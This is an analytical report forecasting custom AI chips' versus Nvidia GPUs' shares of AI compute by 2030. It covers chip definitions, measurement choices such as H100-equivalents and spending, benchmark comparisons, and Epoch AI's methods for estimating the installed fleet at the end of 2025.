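# Custom AI Chips and Nvidia GPUs in 2030: Forecasting Their Shares of AI Compute

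## What counts as a custom AI chip, and what counts as the fleet

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for large matrix calculations. A neural network stores what it has learned in matrices, which are tables of numbers. To produce each word of an answer, a computer multiplies these tables by numbers that represent the text so far. Training sets the values in the tables by repeating such multiplications over enormous amounts of data. Inference, which means running the finished model, repeats them for every user. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but only a few operations at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel, with very fast memory beside them.

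Nvidia is the largest seller of accelerators. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI buy or rent Nvidia's chips and also develop their own. Forecasters disagree about how much of the world's AI compute these custom chips will supply by 2030, and their forecasts can be compared only if they all distinguish custom chips from Nvidia's in the same way.

### Merchant GPUs and custom chips

A merchant GPU (graphics processing unit) is an accelerator that a vendor, mainly Nvidia or AMD, sells to any buyer. GPUs were first designed to draw images, and they still handle many kinds of parallel computation. A custom chip, also called a custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) or XPU, is an accelerator that one company designs or commissions, mostly for its own data centers.

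The oldest large family of custom AI chips is Google's tensor processing unit, or TPU. Its core is a systolic array, a square grid of multiply-and-add units in which each unit passes its result to a neighbor, so the chip doesn't have to access memory after every step. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that Google enlarged this grid from 128 by 128 units to 256 by 256 in the sixth generation and doubled peak speed on the same manufacturing process and a similar area of silicon.

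Earlier TPUs had much lower peak speeds than Nvidia's chips of the same date, which Patel and colleagues attribute to Google building them mainly for its own use. Google preferred reliable hardware to hardware that runs at its limit. Until 2023, its main AI workload was recommendation models for search and advertising, which need relatively little arithmetic for each byte of data they move. Google also had few outside buyers, so it had little reason to advertise a peak speed that the chip could not sustain.

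Software separates the two kinds of chip at least as much. Nvidia's GPUs run on CUDA, its programming platform, which many open-source libraries support from the start. TPU programs have mostly used Google's own framework, JAX, and Google doesn't offer its best internal tools to outside customers. The gap is narrowing, though. In October 2026, Meta was serving AI models in production on TPUs, mostly without rewriting them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. It used a version of the SGLang inference engine that works directly with PyTorch, the framework Meta created.

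The research group Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, covers most of the families that matter for 2030:

- Google's TPU has been in production since 2016.
- Amazon's Trainium comes from its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and Anthropic is its largest outside user.
- Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom.
- Microsoft has a chip called Maia and has disclosed little about how many it runs.
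- OpenAI has a chip with Broadcom, due for deployment by the end of 2026 according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays. It is presumably the inference processor Jalapeño, which Oracle also plans to deploy, as CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026) reports.
- Nvidia's data-center GPUs come in generations: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin.
- AMD's equivalent line is Instinct.

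### How a TPU reaches a data center

Many companies contribute to a "Google chip" such as Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU. Google's engineers set its architecture, including the number of arithmetic units, the amount of memory and the links to other chips. They work directly with the people who will use it. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* describes researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, asking TPU engineers for the features a particular model needs.

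Broadcom, the design partner, then turns the architecture into a physical layout and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Broadcom's cost for each good die depends on the wafer price and the yield, the fraction of dies that work. The next component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. SemiAnalysis's *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (2023) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied the HBM for every TPU since the second generation. TSMC joins the dies and memory into one module using CoWoS, an advanced packaging process whose capacity AI chip designers compete for. Power circuitry, a circuit board, assembly and testing complete the module.

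Google buys the finished module from Broadcom, whose production costs include the dies, memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at about 60 percent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65 percent. At a 60 percent margin, Google pays about $2,500 for a module that costs $1,000 to make. That price excludes networking equipment, which Broadcom reports separately. The racks also need a building and electricity, and in late 2025 Patel and colleagues considered power the main limit on how fast Google could deploy TPUs.

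Google split the eighth generation of its TPU into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Broadcom's exclusive role in the program ended in December 2025, when the Taiwanese designer MediaTek joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that Broadcom handles the training chip and MediaTek the inference chip. Marvell, another design firm, signed a co-design agreement with Google in August 2026, according to Hart (2026) in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*. Amazon keeps more of the work in-house through Annapurna. Its partners Marvell and Alchip reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from the TPU.

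### Why a large buyer designs its own chip

The most obvious reason to build a custom chip is to pay a smaller supplier's margin. Epoch AI uses a margin of about 75 percent for Nvidia's GPUs, at which a part that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. At Broadcom's estimated margin, the same part sells for $2,500. Nvidia also earns a margin on much of the surrounding system, including processors, switches and cables. Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google about 44 percent less to own and run than a Blackwell GPU in an Nvidia GB200 server, with about 10 percent less peak speed. That works out to roughly 38 percent less per unit of peak compute. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis's own cost model and reflects Google's purchase price. Customers who rent the chips also pay Google a margin, so they save 30 percent at most.

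An alternative chip supplier has value even to a buyer that never uses its chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI cut the cost of its Nvidia fleet by about 30 percent before deploying any TPUs. They treat Nvidia's equity investment in OpenAI as a disguised discount, which is an interpretation of the deal, since no list price changed.

Designing its own chip also frees a company from relying on Nvidia to allocate it scarce GPUs, but the company still competes with Nvidia for TSMC's capacity. MediaTek has reportedly asked TSMC for seven times its previous packaging capacity to fill Google's orders (The Next Web).

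Companies must pay a fixed cost to get these gains. Chip design, test production and a software stack cost about as much for ten thousand chips as for a million, so the companies with programs are among the largest buyers of compute. If a chip falls short of its planned volume, its designer bears the loss. Intel missed a $500 million sales target in 2024 for its Gaudi accelerator, a merchant product, and wrote off $361 million of related inventory in 2025.

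A chip designed for one workload can also suit the next one poorly. The TPUs Google had designed around recommendation models lacked raw speed when large language models took over. The sixth generation nearly matched the H100's speed but arrived two years after it. It also had two stacks of HBM to the H100's five, so engineers had to divide large models carefully across many chips. Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler specialists, can do this, but a smaller customer may prefer to buy from Nvidia. TPUs are also harder than GPUs to place with other cloud companies. Nvidia has invested in several specialist cloud providers, and Patel and colleagues think these providers have good reason not to host a rival's hardware.

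### The borderline cases

The definition of a custom chip assumes that the company that designs it also buys it, which is less and less true of the TPU. Google has rented TPUs to cloud customers since 2018. In October 2025 Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs. Patel and colleagues divided these into 400,000 that Broadcom would sell to Anthropic as finished racks and 600,000 that Anthropic would rent through Google Cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google was selling TPUs as hardware while keeping most for itself. In October Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer TPUs on its own cloud, and Parekh cites reporting that OpenAI also plans to buy them. In *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, the graphics-industry analyst Peddie concludes that Google has just become a merchant silicon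 vendor.

This report classifies a chip by who designed it, so a TPU counts as custom whoever buys, rents or houses it. The same goes for Trainium and for OpenAI's chip in an Oracle data center. Classifying by buyer would fairly describe Google's business, but it would make the 400,000 purchased TPUs merchant chips and the 600,000 rented ones custom, though they are the same part and serve the same company's models. The difference is large enough to affect a forecast, since 400,000 Ironwoods have the computing power of about 920,000 Nvidia H100s, and the whole world bought a little over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Because "custom" here doesn't mean "for in-house use", a forecast that includes large outside sales of TPUs should list them separately within the custom total, as other forecasters may count them as merchant chips.

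Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU is the reverse case. It is a specialized inference chip, not a GPU, based on technology from the start-up Groq and made by Samsung. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026), Rubin GPUs process the user's prompt and hold the model's working memory, which takes heavy computation and a lot of storage. The LPUs then generate the answer token by token, where delay matters most. Each LPU has only 500 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, and a full rack has 128 gigabytes, too little to hold a very large model without the GPUs. The LPU's architecture resembles that of a custom ASIC, but Nvidia sells it on the open market, so it counts as a merchant chip. The comparison that matters for 2030 is therefore between custom and merchant chips, and "GPU against ASIC" only roughly approximates it.

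Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 count as merchant chips, listed separately from Nvidia's and AMD's, because they compete for customers in the Chinese market. Cambricon began with something close to a single client, which observers widely take to be ByteDance and which supplied 79 percent of its 2024 revenue, but four new large buyers entered its top five the next year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 volume at 530,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of the world total, and Cambricon's works out to under 30,000. Many tallies sort chips only into Nvidia and everything else, and treating everything else as custom would wrongly add those five percentage points to the custom share. Chips that a Chinese internet company designs for its own data centers do count as custom, as Google's do.

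### Shipments, fleet, owners and users

Shipments are the chips that suppliers deliver in a given period. The installed fleet is every accelerator in service on a given date, which means all past shipments minus chips that have failed or been retired. Custom chips can have very different shares of the two. Suppose they make up 20 percent of a fleet of 20 million H100-equivalents, and 40 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents shipped the following year. With no retirements, their share of the fleet is then 30 percent, 10 percentage points below their share of that year's shipments.

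Growth on that scale is realistic. By Epoch AI's count, 2025 alone accounted for about half of all the computing power the major designers had ever sold. Retirement is harder to predict. Epoch AI gives a likely lifespan of three to six years, and Patel and colleagues give an economic life of four to five, so chips from 2025 may or may not still be running in 2030.

Chips also start running some time after they are delivered. Vendors book revenue when hardware reaches their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", but didn't make clear whether they were running or only on site.

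A count of the fleet should record who owns the chips separately from who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's heaviest users of accelerators, hardly appear as owners. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

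Some of these arrangements have no single obvious owner. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the contracts that an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes instead of cash. Where that equipment is a TPU rack, Google designed it, Broadcom leases it out, Anthropic uses it, and a fourth company may own the building. A count by designer includes the rack as custom compute, but the rack is not part of Google's own holdings, and Google's role as designer does not imply that Google decides what runs on it.

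## Choosing the measure: chips, servers, money or computing power

Custom chips' share of the AI chip market can be measured by units, money, electricity or computing power. The same fleet can be 50 percent custom by one measure and 22 percent by another, so a forecast of the share means little unless it states the measure. Forecasters and analysts use eight measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Question it answers |
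|---|---|---|
| Chips | Accelerator modules delivered or in service | How many parts do factories have to make? |
| Servers | Boxes or racks containing accelerators | How much business is there for server assemblers? |
| Buyer's spending | What the final customer pays for chips or whole systems | Where do AI budgets go? |
| Supplier's revenue | Sales that Nvidia, Broadcom and other vendors report | Which vendors earn the money? |
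| Packaging revenue | What TSMC earns from joining each designer's dies and memory | Who has secured scarce production capacity? |
| Power draw | Watts the chips can use | How much electricity does each kind of chip need? |
| Peak operations | Calculations per second on the specification sheet | How much computing could the chips do at most? |
| Work done | Answers generated or training completed | How much AI do the chips run? |

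Work done is closest to what people usually mean by a share of AI compute, but companies rarely disclose it. Peak operations are the usual substitute because anyone with chip counts and specifications can calculate them.

Even a count of chips depends on whether it counts dies or modules. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. He was counting the two dies in each module separately, while Epoch AI counts the same shipments as 3 million. If Nvidia and Google had shipped equal numbers of modules, counting Nvidia's dies but Google's modules would put the custom share at 33 percent instead of 50.

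Servers are even harder to compare because their sizes vary widely. A million Nvidia GPUs fill 125,000 eight-GPU servers or about 13,900 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. A million custom chips mounted four to a server would fill 250,000 servers. With equal numbers of chips, the custom share of servers would be 67 percent against eight-GPU servers, or 95 percent against NVL72 racks if each rack counts as one server.

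Supplier revenue is useful because companies report it, but their figures cover different things. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, with roughly 65 percent from custom accelerators and the rest from networking chips. Nvidia's data-center revenue also includes networking, along with some complete servers. Amazon does much of Trainium's design in-house, which generates no revenue for an outside supplier. When Google resells a TPU it bought from Broadcom, adding the two companies' sales counts the chip twice.

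Packaging is closer to a physical measure, because TSMC's price for it excludes Nvidia's and Broadcom's margins. It gives more weight to large modules, which take up more of each wafer. Packaging also happens before delivery, so it shows what will ship soon rather than what is already running.

Epoch AI calculates power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. A whole data center draws about twice as much, but this overhead doesn't affect the shares if it is proportionally the same for every kind of chip. Power is a useful measure where electricity limits construction, but the work done per megawatt can vary widely. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports Nvidia's own measurement that its Vera Rubin racks process up to 30 times as much agentic work per megawatt as its GB300 racks. The 30-fold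 figure is the most favorable case, but even a much smaller gain would make megawatts a poor guide to output.

### A million TPUs and a million GPUs

The H100-equivalent (H100e) is the usual unit of peak operations. Epoch AI calculates it as follows:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

The operations are "dense", meaning that the count excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of them per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) can perform about 4,600 trillion, or 2.3 H100e. Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU in its rack-scale form, can perform about 5,000 trillion, or 2.5 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is equivalent to 0.66 H100e.

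The table below combines these ratings with Epoch AI's price estimates. The last three rows give the custom chip's share of a fleet with a million of that chip and a million GB300s, using the middle of the GB300's price range.

| | TPU v7 | Trainium2 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $12,000 | $4,000 | $38,000–49,000 |
| H100e per chip | 2.3 | 0.66 | 2.5 |
| Price per H100e | $5,200 | $6,100 | $15,000–20,000 |
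| Custom share of chips | 50% | 50% | |
| Custom share of spending | 22% | 8% | |
| Custom share of peak operations | 48% | 21% | |

For the TPU, counting chips gives almost the right share of computing power, while counting dollars gives less than half that share. For Trainium2, counting chips overstates the custom share of computing power by more than a factor of two, and counting dollars again understates it. Converting a forecast of custom chip units into computing power therefore requires knowing which chips they are.

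Unit counts can also understate growth within a single chip family. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100e, because a larger share were newer, faster models.

A share of spending can be converted into a share of peak operations if one more number is available. Let *s* be the custom share of spending, and *r* the peak operations a dollar buys in custom chips divided by what it buys in merchant chips. The custom share of peak operations is then

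*rs* ÷ (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

For the TPU and the GB300, *r* is about 3.3. If custom chips took 30 percent of spending at that ratio, they would supply 59 percent of peak operations.

The answer changes a lot if "spending" covers more than chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that owning and running a complete Ironwood system costs about 38 percent less per unit of peak compute than a system using Nvidia's GB200, which implies an *r* of only about 1.6. The same 30 percent of spending would then mean 41 percent of peak operations. Both systems also need networking, processors, buildings and electricity, so the difference in chip prices has less effect on the total cost. Anyone applying the conversion to a spending forecast first needs to know whether the forecast covers chips, servers or whole data centers.

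### Why the shares of money differ

The chips differ much less in production cost than in price. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to produce, and that a B200, the GPU before the B300, costs Nvidia $5,700 to $7,300. Most of the gap in price comes from Nvidia's larger margin. If Broadcom's margin were 75 percent, like Nvidia's, instead of about 60 percent, a TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $20,000 instead of $12,500. The TPUs' share of spending in the example would then be 31 percent instead of 22 percent.

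Two other differences explain much of the rest. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more high-bandwidth memory than the B200, which at $15 per gigabyte adds $1,500 to the production cost and, at Nvidia's margin, $6,000 to the price. Epoch AI's GB300 price range also probably includes part of the accompanying processor and other server components, because it was derived from the prices of complete racks, with an adjustment for networking. The TPU price is for the module alone.

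The TPU price is uncertain, partly because Broadcom's margin is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the v7 costs $9,800 to $14,700, while other published estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000. UBS put Broadcom's margin on custom chips at 55 percent, but Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent on an earnings call in early 2026. Across the full range of both prices, the TPUs' share of spending in the example could be anywhere from 17 to 28 percent.

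Trainium2, by contrast, is cheap because Amazon bargains hard with the design partners it does use, which leaves them little margin. SemiAnalysis puts the chip's cost to Amazon at about $4,000, less than a fifth of the price of an H100, although it has about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed and a similar amount of memory.

The prices used for custom chips are all what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers. Epoch AI warns that these prices make TPU and Trainium look better in comparisons of performance per dollar, because an outside customer would probably pay more. As Google sells more TPUs to other companies, the average price will start to include Google's margin. Custom chips could then account for a larger share of spending even if their shares of chip numbers and computing power stayed the same.

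Memory prices have also made the 2025 figures less reliable. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory will take 47 percent of the major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending rises by 50 percent. Non-memory spending would then fall by about 9 percent in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with growing orders for accelerators unless the memory figure includes the memory inside them.

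The effect on the price ratios depends on how much memory each chip carries: 192 gigabytes on a TPU v7, about 288 on a GB300 and 96 on a Trainium2. If high-bandwidth memory doubled from $15 to $30 per gigabyte and suppliers passed on only the extra cost, the TPU's price would rise by 24 percent, the GB300's by 10 percent and Trainium2's by 36 percent. The cheaper chips' prices would rise by a larger percentage because memory makes up more of their price. The TPUs' share of spending in the example would rise only from 22 to 24 percent, and it would be about the same if Nvidia and Broadcom kept their percentage margins. The amount of compute a dollar buys would change more, so a forecast in 2027 dollars, converted at 2025 prices, would overstate the fleet of both kinds of chip.

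### Why peak operations differ from work done

Number formats are the first complication. A chip can store and multiply numbers with 16, 8 or 4 bits, and fewer bits mean faster but less precise arithmetic. Speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so Epoch AI argues that the format rarely matters when comparing chips. The GB300 is an exception. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists it at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed. Ironwood is no faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones.

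If each chip in the million-chip example is rated at its fastest number format, the TPUs' share of peak operations falls from 48 percent to about 23 percent. Total processing performance, a compromise measure that multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, puts their share at 38 percent. Epoch AI uses this measure to rank chips by performance per dollar. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, the GB300 scores 2.33, Trainium2 4.38 and the sixth-generation TPU v6e 5.88. Trainium2 therefore provides 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 on this measure, compared with nearly 3 times as much in 8-bit operations.

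The same problem affects the next TPUs. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* gives a full group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips 121 exaflops of 4-bit compute, nearly three times the 8-bit figure for an Ironwood group. If the 8t follows the usual pattern and runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4, each chip is worth about 3.2 H100e, around 1.4 times an Ironwood.

Memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. Each 8-bit weight is one byte and needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. It therefore has to generate tokens for nearly 300 users at once to keep its arithmetic units busy, and with fewer users much of its peak speed goes unused.

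This gap has been widening. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's best chips doubled every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. At those rates, speed grows about elevenfold in five years and bandwidth less than threefold. They also criticize estimates that use 16-bit speed for older chips and 4-bit speed for newer ones, which makes progress look nearly twice as fast as they found.

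Large models run on many chips at once, which also have to wait for data from one another. Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, therefore proposed a measure for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as operations. Li applied it to chip sales in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps and calls tools along the way, grew 4.6 times, while peak 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Custom chips' share of this capacity may therefore also differ from their share of H100e.

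A chip's speed in training can fall far below its peak. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that 256 GB300s trained DeepSeek V3 at 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU, about a third of their 8-bit peak. The older GB200 has the same 8-bit peak and counts as equal to the GB300 in H100e, but it reached 606 trillion in the same comparison.

Software accounts for some of these differences. Nvidia spent about 1.4 million GPU-hours testing ways to speed up training on chips that customers already had. A model can also suit one chip better than another. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* says that a model designed for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs may not make full use of AMD's chips or Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

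### Measurements on the same workload

Until 2026, outsiders had to compare TPUs and Trainium with GPUs mostly by their specifications. That year, SemiAnalysis added both to InferenceX, its open benchmark of systems running AI models. The benchmark measures how many tokens a system generates per dollar of estimated cost at different speeds per user. Because a system can serve many users slowly or a few quickly, each chip gets a curve rather than a single score.

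SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gave the first such results for Ironwood in September. The test ran Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, in 8-bit format on every chip. The same chips processed the prompt and generated the answer, one token at a time. Ironwood delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis calculated costs for both Google and an outside customer.

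A harder test, AgentX, replays real coding sessions in which a model works through many steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, introduced it in August with contexts of up to a million tokens. In more than 95 percent of cases the system can reuse stored results from earlier steps, so performance depends heavily on memory. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, ran it on Ironwood in November with four models:

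- On GLM-5.2 in 8-bit format, Ironwood generated 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, the B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips still won when they used 4-bit arithmetic, at some cost in accuracy.
- On Qwen3.5, Ironwood beat the GB300 at every speed when both used 8 bits, and roughly matched it when the GB300 used 4.
- On Kimi K3, it was competitive with the GB300 and generated 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X.
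- On Meta's Muse Spark Open, a model designed with GPUs in mind, it was competitive.

Nvidia responded with an improved 4-bit entry for the GB300. For outside customers, its performance per dollar was still 1.64 times worse than Ironwood's across most of the curve, though Shan and colleagues think further work could give Nvidia a slight lead. The ranking therefore depends partly on how much effort engineers have put into each combination of chip and model.

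Trainium3 joined the benchmark at the end of November. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found that it gave better performance per dollar than every other accelerator except Vera Rubin, at all the speeds tested. They attribute this partly to Amazon's low costs and partly to the chip's design, which lets it use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces. Its weaker point was the delay before the first token.

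These results are good evidence that custom chips' low price per H100e reflects real performance, not just specifications. They are weaker evidence about shares of compute, because they cover only inference, the dollar figures depend on SemiAnalysis's cost estimates, and specialists tuned the software. Performance per dollar is also a poor guide to performance per chip. If a TPU system costs 60 percent as much as a GPU system with the same number of chips, and generates 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar, each TPU generates only 90 percent as many tokens as each GPU. H100e would then weight the two chips about correctly, since an Ironwood has 92 percent of a GB300's peak 8-bit performance.

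## Estimating each designer's share of the compute installed today

No company publishes how much computing power it has sold. Nvidia reports revenue, Google discloses nothing about TPU volumes, and Amazon has given one cumulative figure for one chip. Outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from financial data, then convert that number to H100-equivalents. The most complete public estimates are in Epoch AI's dataset, which You, Somala and Edelman maintain and describe in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

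The dataset counts chips that suppliers have delivered, whether or not they are running yet. Most of its estimates have a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 above and below the middle value. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into compute and networking. Compute brought in $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among GPU models, mostly using Nvidia's statements on earnings calls. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 and made up nearly 70 percent of compute revenue the next quarter. By October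 2025, the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing each model's revenue by its average price. For the third calendar quarter of 2025, this gives 541,000 B300s, 347,000 B200s, and 127,000 H100s and H200s, or about 2.4 million H100e in total.

The price is the weakest input, because the compute revenue includes some complete servers. Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. From Nvidia's accounts, Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper, which would mean 5 million chips at that price. Epoch AI therefore assumes a higher average price, about $28,000 for 2024, partly to allow for server parts.

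With those prices, the model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025, while Nvidia's stated totals are 4 million and 3 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent too low, which rounding can't explain. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be slightly too high, or that it has assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but it leaves the difference unresolved. The model is closer for the H20, a weakened Hopper for the Chinese market. It estimates 2024 sales of 963,000, and analysts cited by Reuters put them at about 1 million.

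### Google: working back from Broadcom's accounts

Google's TPU spending appears in its supplier's revenue, mixed with other customers' chips and with networking equipment. The calculation for 2024 goes as follows:

1. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for its fiscal year 2024.
2. Its executives said that custom accelerators made up roughly 65 to 70 percent of AI semiconductor revenue, which gives $7.9 to $8.5 billion.
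3. The other large customer was Meta, which spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Meta disclosed the sum because Broadcom's chief executive sits on its board. Subtracting it leaves about $7.25 billion for Google, in the middle of the range.
4. The average TPU cost Google about $3,630, so $7.25 billion bought 2.0 million chips.
5. The average TPU had a third of an H100's peak speed, so those chips came to about 0.67 million H100e.

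The price in step 4 comes from Epoch AI's estimates of production cost and Broadcom's margin. A TPU v5p, the training chip of the time, cost $2,300 to $2,900 to make. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, a cost of $2,600 and a margin of 57.5 percent, the price is $2,600 ÷ 0.425, or about $6,100. Epoch AI's simulation gives $6,000.

The average also depends on which TPUs Broadcom was making. Epoch AI's estimates for calendar 2024 include three models:

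| | TPU v5e | TPU v5p | TPU v6e | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price to Google | $2,700 | $6,000 | $4,100 | $3,630 (average) |
| Chips | 1.45 million | 0.52 million | 0.21 million | 2.19 million |
| Google's spending | $3.9 billion | $3.1 billion | $0.9 billion | $7.9 billion |
| H100e per chip | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.33 (average) |
| H100e | 0.29 million | 0.24 million | 0.20 million | 0.73 million |

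These totals are about 9 percent higher than the ones in the list. Much of the gap probably comes from the different periods they cover. Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, so the calendar year includes two months of its larger fiscal 2025.

The estimate depends far more on the mix of chip models than on timing. A billion dollars bought about 73,000 H100e of v5e chips or 229,000 H100e of v6e chips. In 2024, the v6e made up a tenth of the chips but more than a quarter of their computing power. Google says little about when production moves from one model to the next, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports and conversations with people who know the program. In January 2026, it concluded that Google switches models faster than it had assumed. According to its changelog, that revision and slightly lower margins raised its estimate of total TPU computing power by 36 percent,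 while the number of chips rose by 5 percent and their cost by 3 percent.

For 2025, Epoch AI had no customer figure to subtract, so it assumed that Google accounted for about 90 percent of Broadcom's $13 billion in custom-chip revenue, or about $12 billion. Scaling up the 2024 figure by the roughly 75 percent rise in Google's total capital spending gives $12 to $13 billion, and other analysts' models range from $11 to $13 billion. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but the three results aren't independent, because the 90 percent is itself extrapolated from analysts' estimates.

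The methods for the other designers are simpler. Epoch AI uses much the same method for AMD as for Nvidia, bases its Amazon estimate on the company's disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and combines analysts' volume estimates for Huawei. *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch AI checks all the estimates together, by calculating the wafers, packaging and memory the estimated chips would have used and comparing the totals with outside estimates of supply.

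### The fleet at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the designers it covers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. It put the total at more than 15 million in its first release, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 8, 2026. Much of the increase comes from the final quarter of 2025, when suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100e.

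The shares below are calculated from the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates through September 2025 and the fourth-quarter figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. For Trainium2, the calculation uses the volume Amazon disclosed.

| End of year | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon | Huawei and Cambricon | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 95% | 5% | no data | no data | no data | 0.3 million |
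| 2023 | 87% | 13% | no data | no data | no data | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 69% | 14% | 8% | 6% | 3% | 6.8 million |
| 2025 | 66% | 18% | 6% | 6% | 4% | 20.5 million |

Nvidia had about two-thirds of the total at the end of 2025, and custom chips (Google's and Amazon's) had 24 percent. In its own summary, Epoch AI says only that Nvidia has "over 60%". Nvidia's share would be 64 percent with the higher Trainium2 count that Epoch AI used until March 2026, and 68 percent with Nvidia's stated Hopper and Blackwell totals instead of the modelled ones. The evidence reasonably supports a range of 60 to 68 percent.

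Google's 18 percent is less certain. If Epoch AI's TPU estimates were wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction every quarter, the true share could be as low as 13 percent or as high as 25 percent. Errors in the product mix should partly cancel over time, but an error in Broadcom's margin would not, because it would affect every quarter in the same way.

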